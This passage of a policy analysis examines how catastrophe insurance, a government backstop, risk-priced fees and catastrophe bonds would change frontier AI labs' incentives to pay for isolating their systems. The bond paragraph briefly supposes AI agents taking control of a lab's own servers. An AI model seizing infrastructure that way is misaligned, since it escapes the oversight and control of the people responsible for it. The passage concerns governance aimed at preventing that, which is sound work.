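Insurers may refuse to name a price for very large risks. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell a frontier lab up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. The market would probably fail for policies much above $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Insurers typically aim to pay out between 40% and 60% of their premiums, so that price would normally mean they expected to lose the full $2 billion once every 17 to 25 years, but here part of it would be a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

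### What a government backstop would change

A backstop is a government promise to pay for losses too large for private insurers. After the 11 September 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or raised prices enormously. Some construction projects halted because banks wouldn't lend without insurance. Congress agreed to share the cost of future attacks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI, modelled partly on Price–Anderson.

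Whether the government charged for its promise would matter a great deal. Suppose the $500 billion lab faces strict liability. Private insurers cover the first $20 billion of damage, which Trout estimates is about the most they could provide, and the government covers the rest. The table assumes that premiums match the risk exactly and ignores the insurers' costs and profit.

| Arrangement | Expected cost to the lab without isolation | Expected cost with isolation | Saving |
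|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, with $500bn to lose | $1.5bn | $1bn | $0.5bn |
| $20bn of private cover and a free backstop | $0.06bn | $0.04bn | $0.02bn |
| $20bn of private cover and a backstop priced by risk | $15bn | $10bn | $5bn |

A free backstop would make the lab much less careful than it would be with no insurance, because taxpayers would bear nearly all of the loss. If the backstop were priced by risk, the lab would spend $1 billion on isolation. It would also not go ahead with a project that would earn it only $3 billion, which neither negligence nor strict liability could prevent.

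That price would work much like the fee for large training runs that Trout has proposed elsewhere. The lab would pay before anything went wrong, even if no outsider could sue. Such a fee could cover research inside labs without any change to tort law, though it would be closer to a tax than to insurance. It would not by itself help a company in Hugging Face's position, whose loss was too small and of the wrong kind.

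Investors might take on part of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. In principle, a bond's terms could make investors lose their money if agents took control of a lab's own servers, even if nobody sued. Investors would then demand higher interest from labs with poor isolation, but they would need nearly as much information as an insurer to identify those labs.

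A priced backstop would also require officials to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If they thought the lab's project had a 0.03% chance of causing one, and that isolation would cut it to 0.02%, the lab would save only $0.5 billion by buying the isolation, so it would not buy it. Unlike a jury, which has to make its estimate after an accident and for one lab at a time, officials could at least make theirs before the research began, revise it each year and apply the same method to every lab.
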